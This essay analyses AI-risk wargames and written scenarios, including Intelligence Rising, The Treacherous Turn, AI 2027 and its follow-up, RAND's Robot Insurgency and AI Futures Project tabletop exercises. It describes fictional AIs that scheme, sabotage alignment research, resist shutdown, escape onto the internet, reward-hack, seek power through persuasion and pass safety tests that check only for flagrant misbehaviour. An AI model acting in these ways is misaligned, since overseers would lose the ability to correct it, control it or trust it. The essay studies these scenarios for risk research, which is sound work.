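The best evidence about how these games went comes from the facilitators. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game and ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in all. They wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games and led the process of collecting their reflections. Each facilitator separately listed answers to three questions, including which storylines and strategies recurred. The facilitators then grouped the answers in a joint session.

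The facilitators had to rely partly on memory, because they had filled in a post-game form for only 17 of the 43 games. The form asked for the game's main events, any changes to the format and a ranking of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report to the client. Saeri gave each facilitator a reminder of their own forms but not the others', which helped to keep the first lists separate.

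They report that before the roll in almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. The players knew about the risks. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism gatherings, where concern about AI risk is common. The Chinese government that spent years on validation looks like an exception, if its game was one of the 43. Perhaps the facilitators counted a team as delaying only if it had a system ready and then held it back.

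But the rules gave players a strong reason not to wait. Suppose that in the last round a rival is about to deploy a system that is 50% likely to be safe, and a second team has an equally good one. If the second team holds back, the world has a 50% chance of a good ending, but that team almost certainly doesn't win. If it deploys too, the chance of a good ending falls to 25%, and the team shares the win whenever both systems are safe. A team that only wants to win should deploy, even at much worse odds. In the race model's terms, such a team has an enmity of 1, because a rival's victory is worth no more to it than a catastrophe. One of the American players in the online game realised too late that another team's victory would have been better than everybody losing, and wished for a version in which everyone could win together.

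Real companies may face similar incentives, as the designers argue. But a real company has no final round, so it can gain something by waiting. The finding is good evidence that knowing about AI risk didn't stop people from deploying under these rules, but weaker evidence of what executives would do.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that a dice roll decided whether humanity survived in virtually all the races they describe, which they think everyone should find unacceptable. This was typically true even when the teams had agreed to wait until they could verify safety with very high confidence, and nobody had tried to cheat. The roll is part of the game's design. The designers assume that caution can't make RTAI certain to be safe, much as a spending formula can cap the share of the risk that safety work removes. They may well be right, but playing more games can't confirm it.

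### Three facilitators, one board

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention small variations between facilitators, including in how they decided an advanced AI system's degree of safety, but don't explain what the variations were. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together.

Even a modest difference between two facilitators' odds could change how a game ends. Suppose two facilitators are judging the same final board. One thinks alignment is hard and gives the AI a 30% chance of being safe, so a ten-sided die must show 1 to 3. The other is more hopeful and gives it 70%, so the die can show anything from 1 to 7. On the same roll, the game ends in disaster with the first facilitator and triumph with the second if the die shows 4 to 7, which happens 40% of the time. In general, the chance of opposite endings equals the difference between the two probabilities.

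A facilitator also shapes the game long before the check. In the online game, China's player recalled the facilitator advising in a private call that other countries would condone a military attack on Alphabet. The facilitator later admitted that Alphabet's move had been a surprise and that dice should have decided whether the company could keep its research secret. These were ordinary decisions made under time pressure, but together they helped determine which team reached the safety check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who helped design the game push its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly.

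Military wargamers have argued about this problem for about two centuries. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes how Prussian-style wargames of the 1820s resolved moves with tables and dice, and how by the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow. Current handbooks distinguish rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules decide the outcome, from free adjudication, in which the umpire decides. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the umpire may overrule. The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin calls the adjudicator the dominant player, since whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Intelligence Rising began with free adjudication and has moved towards semi-rigid adjudication, though its safety check seems to have stayed closer to free adjudication.

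Epstein also measured how much the method matters, using AI systems as umpires for 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise. For each action, the umpire set a target number and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and ran the same umpire again on the same actions. The second run changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the umpire could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number itself.

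An umpire with a starting number will obviously be more consistent than one without, as Epstein says, but not necessarily more accurate. Human facilitators may be more or less consistent than these AI systems, though another of Epstein's results seems likely to apply to them too. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. Two facilitators could likewise both report that about half their games ended safely and still disagree about which ones. And while an exercise has hundreds of rulings, the ending of Intelligence Rising can depend on a single one.

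### What a formula would miss

The games let a facilitator decide mainly because players do things that no formula anticipates. In the late game, a team with superior cyber power often steals AI research from a rival, sometimes in the final turn. Suppose that China steals an AI on which Alphabet has done years of safety work. A formula that counts the thief's own safety spending would give China the worst possible odds, while one that treats safety as a property of the stolen system would give it Alphabet's odds. Neither is obviously right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that safety research may not help a team that lacks the skill or time to adapt it to a system it wasn't made for. A facilitator can ask how long the Chinese engineers have had the system and whether they stole the safety research too, then choose odds in between.

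Treaties raise the same difficulty. When teams agree to slow down, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it complies or cheats, and make cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort they put into verification. Usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheats. Microsoft, for example, might promise to finish all the safety research before going further, then secretly carry on. A facilitator can take that into account at the final check, but under a rule that only counted treaty signatures, Microsoft would benefit from its promise.

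A facilitator can also announce a partial outcome, as the one in the 2035 game did. An AI might be safe for the country that built it but frightening to everyone else, or safe for only a few years. Partial outcomes like these are harder to produce with a single yes-or-no roll.

But all these good decisions depend on one person's view of how hard alignment is, and players can't tell how much that view affected the outcome. If an AI turns out misaligned after two companies split their safety research, the lesson might be that companies should share it, or the facilitator might equally think alignment is nearly impossible and would have given anyone poor odds. No one can rerun the game with the same facilitator in the same state of mind, or work out the odds later if nobody wrote them down.

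### More notes and more facilitators

The designers have tried several remedies, including a debrief in which players can challenge rulings. Their objections may reveal gaps in the facilitator's knowledge. This works best when a player knows the subject. A former diplomat can explain why a treaty would have collapsed, but nobody at the table can show that the AI should have had a 60% chance of being safe instead of 40%.

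Facilitators also shared what they had learned with the rest of the team, which made small changes to the rules and materials. This probably made their rulings more alike. As Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede, it also means that their reflections aren't independent, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they had never talked.

In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* described a version of the game in which teams might represent OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek and a full session took four to five hours. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has run the game since 2022, plans to add facilitators. Its team has been growing since 2023, and it recruits through an online form. It doesn't pay new facilitators during training, but gives approved ones a flat fee per game. A larger pool would make it possible to compare many people's rulings if the facilitators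 recorded the odds.

Another wargaming method would suit the safety check. Epstein describes a procedure from Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, in which participants estimate the odds of an action independently and reveal their estimates at the same time. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, so one extreme view has little effect. If five people put the chance that an AI is safe at 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 95%, the die roll gives the AI a 50% chance of being safe, and the group also has a record of how much its members disagreed.

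This would take the decision away from a single person, but the odds would still be based on opinion. Five people who learned about AI risk from the same books could easily agree on 50% and still be badly wrong. The same is true of a larger pool of facilitators. During the study, facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks, which, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues note, limited diversity.

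## From 2023: Misalignment written into the premise

In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator uses dice at the end to decide whether an AI is safe. A designer who doesn't want to rely on a facilitator or dice can instead start the game with an AI that is already misaligned. The designer then doesn't need to set odds, but still has to decide what the AI wants and how much the players know about it.

### The players as the AI

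Kokotajlo's StarCraft mode remained a proposal, but in May 2023 a group of designers finished The Treacherous Turn, the roleplaying game Kokotajlo had also wished for. In it, as Kokotajlo explains, the players together act as a single misaligned AI in the modern world. A game master, the roleplaying equivalent of a facilitator, controls the humans who try to stop it, so no player has the role of a minister or chief executive.

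The starter scenario, A Game Called Reality, shows how the designers specify a faulty goal. According to The Treacherous Turn's *Downloads* page, the AI is an adaptive game-player in an unfamiliar type of game, where its job is to maximise a score consisting of expressions of human happiness. In the version that *AI takeover tabletop RPG The Treacherous Turn* offered to testers, the AI works in a nursing home. It has noticed what looks like a much larger game world outside but can't reach it, so the players look for a way onto the internet. Sessions lasted three to four hours, with a follow-up a week later.

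This goal isn't hostile, but it rewards expressions of happiness rather than happiness itself. The program that learned to collect keys rather than open boxes had the same problem. Smiles and happiness go together as long as the AI can only amuse the residents. Suppose each smile is worth a point and thirty residents each smile twenty times a day. The AI earns 600 points a day in the nursing home. A single video that makes a million strangers smile is worth more than four years there, so the players have a strong motive to escape even though the goal doesn't mention escape. The rules leave some of the interpretation open. If a player proposes to drug the residents, the game master presumably has to decide whether a drugged smile counts.

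The designers also fixed the AI's skills. It specialises in what the rules call physical, agentic and epistemic theory, but it lacks digital theory, and many of the obstacles are digital. It begins in a stage called Confinement. Progress is easy, setbacks are mild, and the scenario rewards outlandish plans, which makes sense for beginners. As a result, a group whose AI gets out of the nursing home in one evening has learned something about what a misaligned AI might try, but not how hard a real escape would be.

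Kokotajlo's case for the game doesn't require its premise of misalignment to be realistic, because the game is meant to "red team" AI safety, which means looking for its weak points as an attacker would. A homeowner can likewise find weak points by walking round the house as a burglar would, even where burglary is rare. The fixed premise also avoids the confusion about the AI team's identity that troubled testers of The Endgame.

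### Agent-4 in both endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a written scenario rather than a game, though about 25 tabletop exercises informed it. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to help build the next one. It trains them to follow its spec but can't check whether the training has worked. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good. Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and is better at AI research than any human. It is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it understands its goals differ from OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them.

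AI 2027 explains why Agent-4 is misaligned, which a game might instead decide with a die roll. OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part of the training aims at honesty. Outside a narrow range of claims that OpenBrain can check, the training can't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely look honest. Agent-4 therefore acquires whatever goals score best, which are roughly to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. It treats the rest of the spec as a constraint, the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation.

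OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their alignment work, and somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. With a Chinese company only months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to continue at full speed or slow down. If they continue, Agent-4 aligns its successor to itself, the AIs gradually come to run the company and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. If they slow down, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, switches to a safer way of developing AI and ends up with aligned systems.

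Only the vote differs between the two endings. Four combinations of Agent-4's alignment and the committee's vote are possible, and the authors wrote two:

| | Committee races | Committee slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 is misaligned | AI takes over and kills almost everyone | Later American AIs are aligned |
| Agent-4 is aligned | No ending written | No ending written |

Drawing a policy lesson also requires the bottom row, where Agent-4 is aligned and slowing down has a downside but no benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that racing with a misaligned Agent-4 always ends in disaster and that slowing down halves the risk. Racing with an aligned Agent-4 is safe, but slowing down then carries a 10% risk of disaster, because a rival's worse AI may get ahead. If *p* is the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, the risk of disaster is *p* for racing and 0.5*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) for slowing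 down, so slowing down is safer if *p* is above one in six. If the rival is so dangerous that the 10% becomes 40%, *p* has to be above 44%. *AI 2027* describes the top row vividly but does not give a value for *p*.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that misalignment was the team's median view when it started, and that people find it hard to change their views, though the team tried to stay open to doing so. Lifland remains generally confused about how likely alignment is to go well. The closest the team came to estimating this was a separate forecast of the goals an AI might have, which included more than one way of being aligned. Lifland recalls that the team gave the goal in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

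A low number like that is normal for a detailed story, and always choosing the most likely event doesn't help. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely option every month will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to write something plausible that was still strange enough, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events.

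The fixed premise also makes assumptions about how hard alignment is. Alignment has to be too hard for OpenBrain at full speed, but easy enough that a few months of slowing down solve it. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried for some time to write a good ending that would survive a harder problem, but couldn't make the politics realistic. The race ending needs alignment to be manageable for Agent-4, which aligns its successor more or less at the first attempt. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a problem so hard for humans should probably be hard for AIs as well. Lifland agreed that the difficulty for humans and the difficulty for AIs are correlated, but estimated that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much thinking into the task as human researchers would. That seems a fair answer, but it helps only if alignment is a problem that more effort can solve.

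### Changing the premise by name

The team published a follow-up whose author, Steven Veld, had joined it through a research training programme. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) lists what it changes from *AI 2027*:

| Assumption | *AI 2027* | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies | OpenBrain, 3–9 months ahead | Three, within a month of one another |
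| Agent-4, when humans move to shut it down | Gives in (slowdown ending) | Resists and escapes |
| Alignment | As hard as the authors thought | Slightly easier |
| US government's reaction | Less competent | Somewhat more competent |
| AI's powers of persuasion | Smaller role | Larger role |
| Timeline | Superhuman AI in 2027 | The same |

Veld treats the number of companies and Agent-4's resistance as the two main changes and the others as minor. The timeline stays the same, although 2027 was not the team's median forecast, because changing too much at once would make the analysis less clear.

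One company's model then removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die, which alarms the public and the government. Agent-4 expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. After the American president orders its shutdown, it releases itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments. But one of OpenBrain's rivals, Elaris Labs, has aligned its own model, Elara-3. With war close, the AIs make a deal that leaves Earth alone and gives three quarters of the rest of the universe to Agent-4 and its Chinese ally. Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

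A reader who doubts this ending can see which assumptions to change. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Suppose we make alignment as hard as it was in *AI 2027* and keep everything else. Elaris may then fail as OpenBrain did, and no AI negotiates on humanity's behalf. Veld also argues that with more companies, it is likelier that at least one will succeed. An invented calculation separates the two effects. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of aligning its AI, or 30% if alignment is slightly easier, and that their chances are independent:

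| Each company's chance | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 49% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% |

Going from one company to three adds 29 percentage points, while easier alignment alone adds only 10, so Veld's description of alignment as a minor change is reasonable on these numbers. But this calculation is only right if the companies succeed or fail independently. If all three use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, they have the same 20% chance as one company, and easier alignment accounts for the whole improvement. Lifland is very uncertain how closely the alignment of different companies' AIs would be linked.

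Criticism can enter in the same way. In comments published with the follow-up, Kokotajlo concedes that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, when it would probably find some way to fight. The follow-up made this objection one of its two main changes, and everyone can read what follows from it, whereas someone who objected to a facilitator's ruling could only hope for a better one next time.

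This tests whether a conclusion depends on a premise, not whether the premise is true. Even as a test of dependence it is rough. Veld wrote only one of the 32 possible combinations of the five changes, the one with all five on, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which change had which effect. Lifland and Kokotajlo were heavily involved in choosing the events, so the follow-up isn't an independent check on their judgement either. Veld also couldn't say whether the final deal was more likely to hold or to collapse into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to work out.

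Veld was surprised that, despite all the changes, the ending came out close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with the rival AIs designing a new AI together to enforce their bargain. Veld had tried two other endings and run into problems with both. Veld doesn't claim to know whether the similarity shows that such a bargain is a robust outcome or only that Veld had read *AI 2027*.

### An attack with no known motive

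RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario fixes the premise for a live group of players. It opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have turned vehicles, drones and robots against their owners and disrupted water and power systems, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Players learn in the second turn that AI agents are responsible. By then, the agents have spread worldwide and begun to take control of factories.

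Smith and colleagues write that they chose this to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI, because people often describe that risk as potentially very large, even though it is unclear how it might come about. Neither a die roll nor anything the players do in the first turn affects who the attacker is.

RAND's designers left out the AI agents' motives, which *AI 2027* works out in detail. The agents don't communicate, and the published report doesn't say whether they are pursuing a goal they picked up in training or one that somebody gave them before losing control. Strictly, then, the scenario specifies loss of control rather than misalignment. The players had to guess at the AI's goals and psychology to decide how to respond, and said they needed to understand a rogue AI's motives better to communicate with it. In Veld's story, the humans can settle with Agent-4 because it wants something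 they can give up. RAND's players had nothing to offer, which may be partly why they discussed isolating data centres and using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

All four groups faced the same crisis and the same attacker, so readers can attribute differences between them to the players rather than the plot. In every run, players wanted to shut down compromised systems but doubted that the government could do it. After learning about the AI, all four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital. Only two groups chose to discuss how the public would react.

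The comparison is imperfect because RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, and the groups were very different. Ten of the fourteen people in the first group were senior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government principals or staff. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or in which the country has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. These runs would work much like Veld's changes, with the advantage that people who didn't write the scenario would decide what happens next.

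### Drills and forecasts

The main advantage of a fixed premise is that every session features a rogue AI. Suppose RAND had instead rolled a die, with a one-in-three chance that a rogue AI was behind the attack. There would have been a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance that none of the four runs featured one, and RAND would have needed twelve runs on average to get four that did. At a minimum of ten people per run, that is 120 participants instead of 40. The difference matters when the participants include former deputy secretaries, who have little free time.

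However, the exercise can't provide evidence about how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided that a rogue AI would attack in all four runs. Participants could still come away thinking the event more likely than they did before, since they have spent two hours dealing with it. Lifland counts a similar effect among the benefits of *AI 2027*, because a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument does. That is useful for readers who had been underestimating the risk, but it may mislead those who had it about right, and readers can't tell from a scenario's vividness which group they are in.

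Players may also guess the culprit. RAND's groups debated several suspects in the first turn, so the twist wasn't obvious to everyone, but an invitation to a "Day After AGI" exercise presumably makes players more likely to suspect an AI. The problem is worse in a game about an AI company, now that *AI 2027* has so many readers. A player who has read it will expect the company's best model to betray her. If she refuses to deploy it, the facilitator can't tell whether she weighed the test results or recognised the plot. RAND could deal with this by keeping the first turn and varying the culprit in the second, with China behind the attack in some sessions and an AI in others. Hearing about an earlier session would then not help players identify the culprit, though RAND would need more sessions to cover each one.

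Defenders of the method can reply that these exercises train a response and don't forecast anything, just as a fire drill assumes a fire without predicting one. RAND's Rich Girven describes preparedness as a discipline that people have to practise before the future arrives. Smith and colleagues argue that the United States probably won't be able to deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises, so it is worth finding out beforehand what officials would wish they had. On this view, the Robot Insurgency should be judged by whether players discovered gaps in their plans, and they did. They found that they had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect and, in one run, realised that the AI might have compromised the phones they needed to coordinate with.

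This seems to me a good defence of RAND's exercises and of The Treacherous Turn, but it doesn't work for *AI 2027*, whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. That goal requires odds of misalignment, and Lifland is looking for a way to estimate them. In one very simple version, which may inform a later scenario, the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company spends on alignment, relative to what it would spend at full speed, and on how well its leaders make decisions. This is close to the spending rule of the 2013 race model with a term added for judgement. Lifland doubts that such a formula helps much until there is a sound way to set its probabilities.

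Even in a training exercise, the likelihood of the scenario matters once players propose spending money. RAND's players looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure. For those measures, it is enough to defend the premise as a training device. The case for other proposals depends on who the attacker is. Players suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other networked machines, and two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Whether the switches are worth those risks depends largely on how often machines will need shutting down, and officials can't learn that from an exercise in which the machines always attack.

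## From 2024: The AI's goals drawn in secret

A game can have a rogue AI in some sessions and a loyal one in others if a random draw sets the AI's goals. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, runs its tabletop exercise this way. A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the team's *About Us* page. The team has run more than thirty sessions, and past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

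Play begins in April 2027 of the team's scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen a copy and runs its own version. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks governments probably won't intervene much before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards. So the designers fix the opening crisis, much as RAND's did in the Robot Insurgency, and roll dice for the AI's goals. Only the AI player learns the result, and the other players have to guess.

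### A lucky roll at The Curve

In November 2024, two groups played the exercise at The Curve, a conference on AI in Berkeley. At one table, the opening roll gave the AIs a goal called "true morality", about as good a result as the dice could have produced. The player who ran OpenAI thought this came close to coherent extrapolated volition, the goal the American team devoted its talent to in the online game of Intelligence Rising.

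The humans did not play especially well. The OpenAI player imitated Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and gave the safety staff what they insisted on but otherwise paid little attention to alignment, reasoning that Altman wouldn't either. When the company tried to raise concerns with the US president, the president's player was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. A die roll later determined who would run a newly merged American AI project. Altman lost, and his player had to continue as Elon Musk. At the end the players agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement was too loose to work.

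The game still ended well, and the OpenAI player attributed that entirely to the opening roll. The player thought misaligned AIs would have caused a bad ending one way or another, and would presumably have blocked a stricter pause. The player also thought misaligned AIs were far more likely in such a situation, because the companies had made some effort on alignment but nothing extraordinary. An observer who saw only the ending might have concluded that this level of effort was enough.

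A game can still end badly after a good roll. Nathan Labenz, who also played at the conference, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* that the United States and China went to war even though the AIs were relatively benign. The OpenAI player thought the game could have gone badly despite the lucky roll.

The same player made another observation that probably doesn't depend on the roll. At some point everyone handed decisions over to the AIs, because anyone who refused expected to lose to a rival who didn't. The AIs didn't need to manipulate anyone beyond appearing helpful and aligned. The player had known about the pressure to hand over decisions but found it stronger than expected. The humans couldn't see the AIs' goals, so they would presumably have felt the same pressure with a worse roll, which makes this observation better evidence than the happy ending.

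### Survival first, and AIs that refused to work

Adler played the AI in 2025. The game had a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one player who represented the whole AI safety community. Adler rolled dice to set the AI's goals and got an AI that put its own survival first. The team and Adler both believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so it would take luck for the first powerful AI to have human values. Rolling before play represents that belief fairly directly, because nothing the players do can improve the result.

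That priority mattered only when the AI's survival conflicted with humanity's good. The humans could therefore make a lot of progress with this AI if they never tried to switch it off, but a government that ordered a shutdown as a precaution might start the conflict it feared.

In another session, the AI started with a mix of traits that one participant called optimistic. It followed its spec, which committed it to goals such as a flourishing future for humanity, but it was also prone to short-sighted "reward hacking", meaning that it would cheat to get a high score on the task in front of it. The Trump administration was by then in charge of the company, and the AI didn't trust it to follow the spec. The participant doubted that the game was realistic. In what may have been the same game, an American AI refused to help make AI more capable until the companies put people it trusted in power,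 but it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

It is hard to say whether this AI was misaligned. It followed its original spec and refused orders from the people who had since taken over. An official at that table would reasonably see an AI trying to choose its own bosses, while a company researcher might think the training had worked. If the rule offered only "aligned" and "misaligned", the facilitator would have to decide whether the AI's makers are the people who wrote the spec or the people who now own the computers.

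In one session all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build much smarter successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. They had the same alignment problem as the humans. This is nearly the opposite of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 aligns its successor without much trouble. The AI player's view of how hard it is for an AI to align its successor must have made the difference. But the refusal might not last in a race, because an AI that expects a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway has the same reason to hurry as its makers do.

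### Plan A and Optimal China

By early 2026, the AI player was drawing its goals from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. One participant played two sessions in which the designers had also changed a government.

The first used a scenario similar to what the team calls Plan A. In it, the US government is much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the team expects the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily because they managed to pause. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) later used the name Plan A for a recommendation in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

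In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The people playing the companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. This time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and more international influence than China. If the talks fail, the United States probably wins the race and accepts some risk of an AI takeover. China knows this and will take almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A game, China couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China could be ahead on safety and put everything into catching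 up on computing power, and still have nothing to offer a leading American company and a government that didn't care about takeover. It also had little time, since play starts about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pushing for a deal early, and wanted to try the scenario again.

The AI in this game was very power-seeking, subject to some ethical constraints, and one of its goals was to follow its spec. The players used OpenAI's published spec for its models. To the extent that the AI followed the spec, it put principles such as human rights first, then obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before anyone talks to it. When a power struggle broke out at an American lab, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt. Copies of the AI with different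 prompts often came into conflict with one another.

The companies' safety tests didn't catch the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI's constraints prevented. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because realistic settings for them are difficult to build, and didn't know how to solve this.

The AIs could gain power through persuasion without breaking any of their rules. Past a certain level of capability, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser, and the AIs turned any conflict between humans to their own advantage. An AI that obeys its spec but wants power can also persuade people to rewrite the spec so that it allows the AI to have power. So a draw that looks fairly safe in the first round, with a misaligned AI that accepts correction, can become dangerous without another roll. The participant wasn't sure that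 real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games. The AIs' persuasiveness is also a setting of the game, and it strongly affects how bad a mixed draw becomes.

Much of what happened had little to do with the AI's goals. Non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important because it was the largest producer of new chips. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added 3 a month, destroying 70 units would raise a month of Taiwan's output from 3% of the total to 10%.

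A reader of the participant's account objected that a handful of AI characters is too few, because identical models with different prompts will have different goals, and there may be millions of them. The game allowed many small factions, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's AIs, which all had essentially the same prompt, made up about a fifth of the AI population at the start and at one point more than half. One draw for the leading company's AI therefore set the goals of a large share of the world's AIs.

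The argument about bargaining power is a good reason to think that a competent American government can save the situation and a competent Chinese one can't, and it would hold whatever the AI wanted. The results of the two games seem to support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because the AI's goals were drawn separately for each game, so the AI may have differed as well as the government. Suppose 60% of draws produce an AI that will try to take over. Two games would then have a 48% chance of getting different kinds of AI (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). To compare the governments fairly, the designers would have to use the same draw in both games or play each version many times.

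### What an AI might end up wanting

Neither the team's description of the exercise nor the players' accounts include the table of goals or its odds. The AI Futures Project writes only that the AGI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, which is consistent with a wide range of odds. Even if an aligned AI came up in just 5% of games, thirty games would have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Players' published accounts aren't a fair sample either, since people tend to write up the games that surprised them.

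The closest thing to a published table is *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027* and sets out goals that Agent-3 might have. Agent-3 is the model in *AI 2027* that can do a human engineer's research work, so it is roughly the AI the exercise begins with. The forecast is about the written scenario and doesn't mention a game.

In the forecast, Agent-3's company puts about 95% of its research effort into making the AI more capable. Automated graders score almost all of the training. Kokotajlo sorts the goals that could come out of this into six kinds and adds two ways of mixing them. Three members of the team then estimated how likely each was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour:

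| Goal | What the AI does | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | Follows the written spec, even where its developers meant something else | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended | Does what its developers meant, even where the spec differs | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version | Follows a distorted form of the spec or the intentions | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | Tries to get high scores, or to do what would have scored highly | 50% | 5% | 20% |
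| Proxies | Pursues things that went along with high scores in training, such as knowledge or resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | Anything else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else mixture | Pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture | Balances several goals against each other all the time | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several of these goals at once. Kokotajlo's first six numbers come to 260%.

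The argument for reinforcement is that whenever an AI follows its spec at the expense of its score, training changes it a little, and this should continue until it cares about the score. Kokotajlo lists several replies. Such conflicts might be rare, and training doesn't go on for ever. Most humans don't become obsessed with their own reward system, apart perhaps from drug addicts. A careful safety team could also test the AI by offering a high score for something the spec plainly forbids, and see whether it does it. Larsen evidently finds these replies more convincing than Kokotajlo does, since Larsen gives reinforcement 5% and Kokotajlo gives it 50%.

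Of the six goals, Kokotajlo gives the distorted version the highest number, 70%. The distortion might happen without anyone intending it. For example, if Agent-3 took seriously the spec's instruction to act in humanity's best interests, it would sometimes stop to ask whether humanity would be better off with slower AI development. But asking would take time away from its tasks, and if it decided to stop work and complain, the engineers would probably treat that as a bug and keep training. So training favours an AI that follows the spec in the wrong sense, by believing that the company's work is good for humanity.

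The evidence for proxies includes an experiment similar to the one with the keys and boxes. A tiny neural network learned to find cheese that was always in the top right of a maze, and when the experimenters moved the cheese, the network still headed for that corner. Similarly, an AI that had learned its skills on thousands of computer games might keep trying to make scores go up. If somebody then added a score counter to the company's messaging software, the counter might distract the AI from its work.

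"Other" covers goals absorbed from science fiction, goals that the AI reaches by its own moral reasoning, and a true morality that any sufficiently smart mind will find and obey, if one exists. The last of these sounds like the lucky draw at The Curve. So an AI with an "other" goal could be the best possible AI or the worst, and a designer who labelled this row "misaligned" would leave out the draw that saved that game.

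The two mixtures would make the AI play differently. Suppose its goals are power and the spec, and the president asks it about merging two labs, a merger that would give the AI more computing power. An AI with a weighted mixture would slant its advice whenever the extra power outweighed the dishonesty. An AI with an if-else mixture might follow the spec wherever the spec is explicit and seek power everywhere else. If the spec explicitly bans lying, that AI would tell the president nothing false, but it could still choose which true facts to mention first.

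Kokotajlo's example of an if-else mixture is an AI that ignores the spec and chases high scores in 95% of circumstances, but obeys the spec in the 5% where it is unambiguous. He thinks many companies and people are similar, ruling out whatever plainly conflicts with their stated principles and then choosing the most profitable or powerful remaining option. The AI in Optimal China fits this description because it seeks power within ethical limits. Tests for flagrant misbehaviour would miss such an AI because it behaves well when a violation would be flagrant.

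### From estimates to a draw

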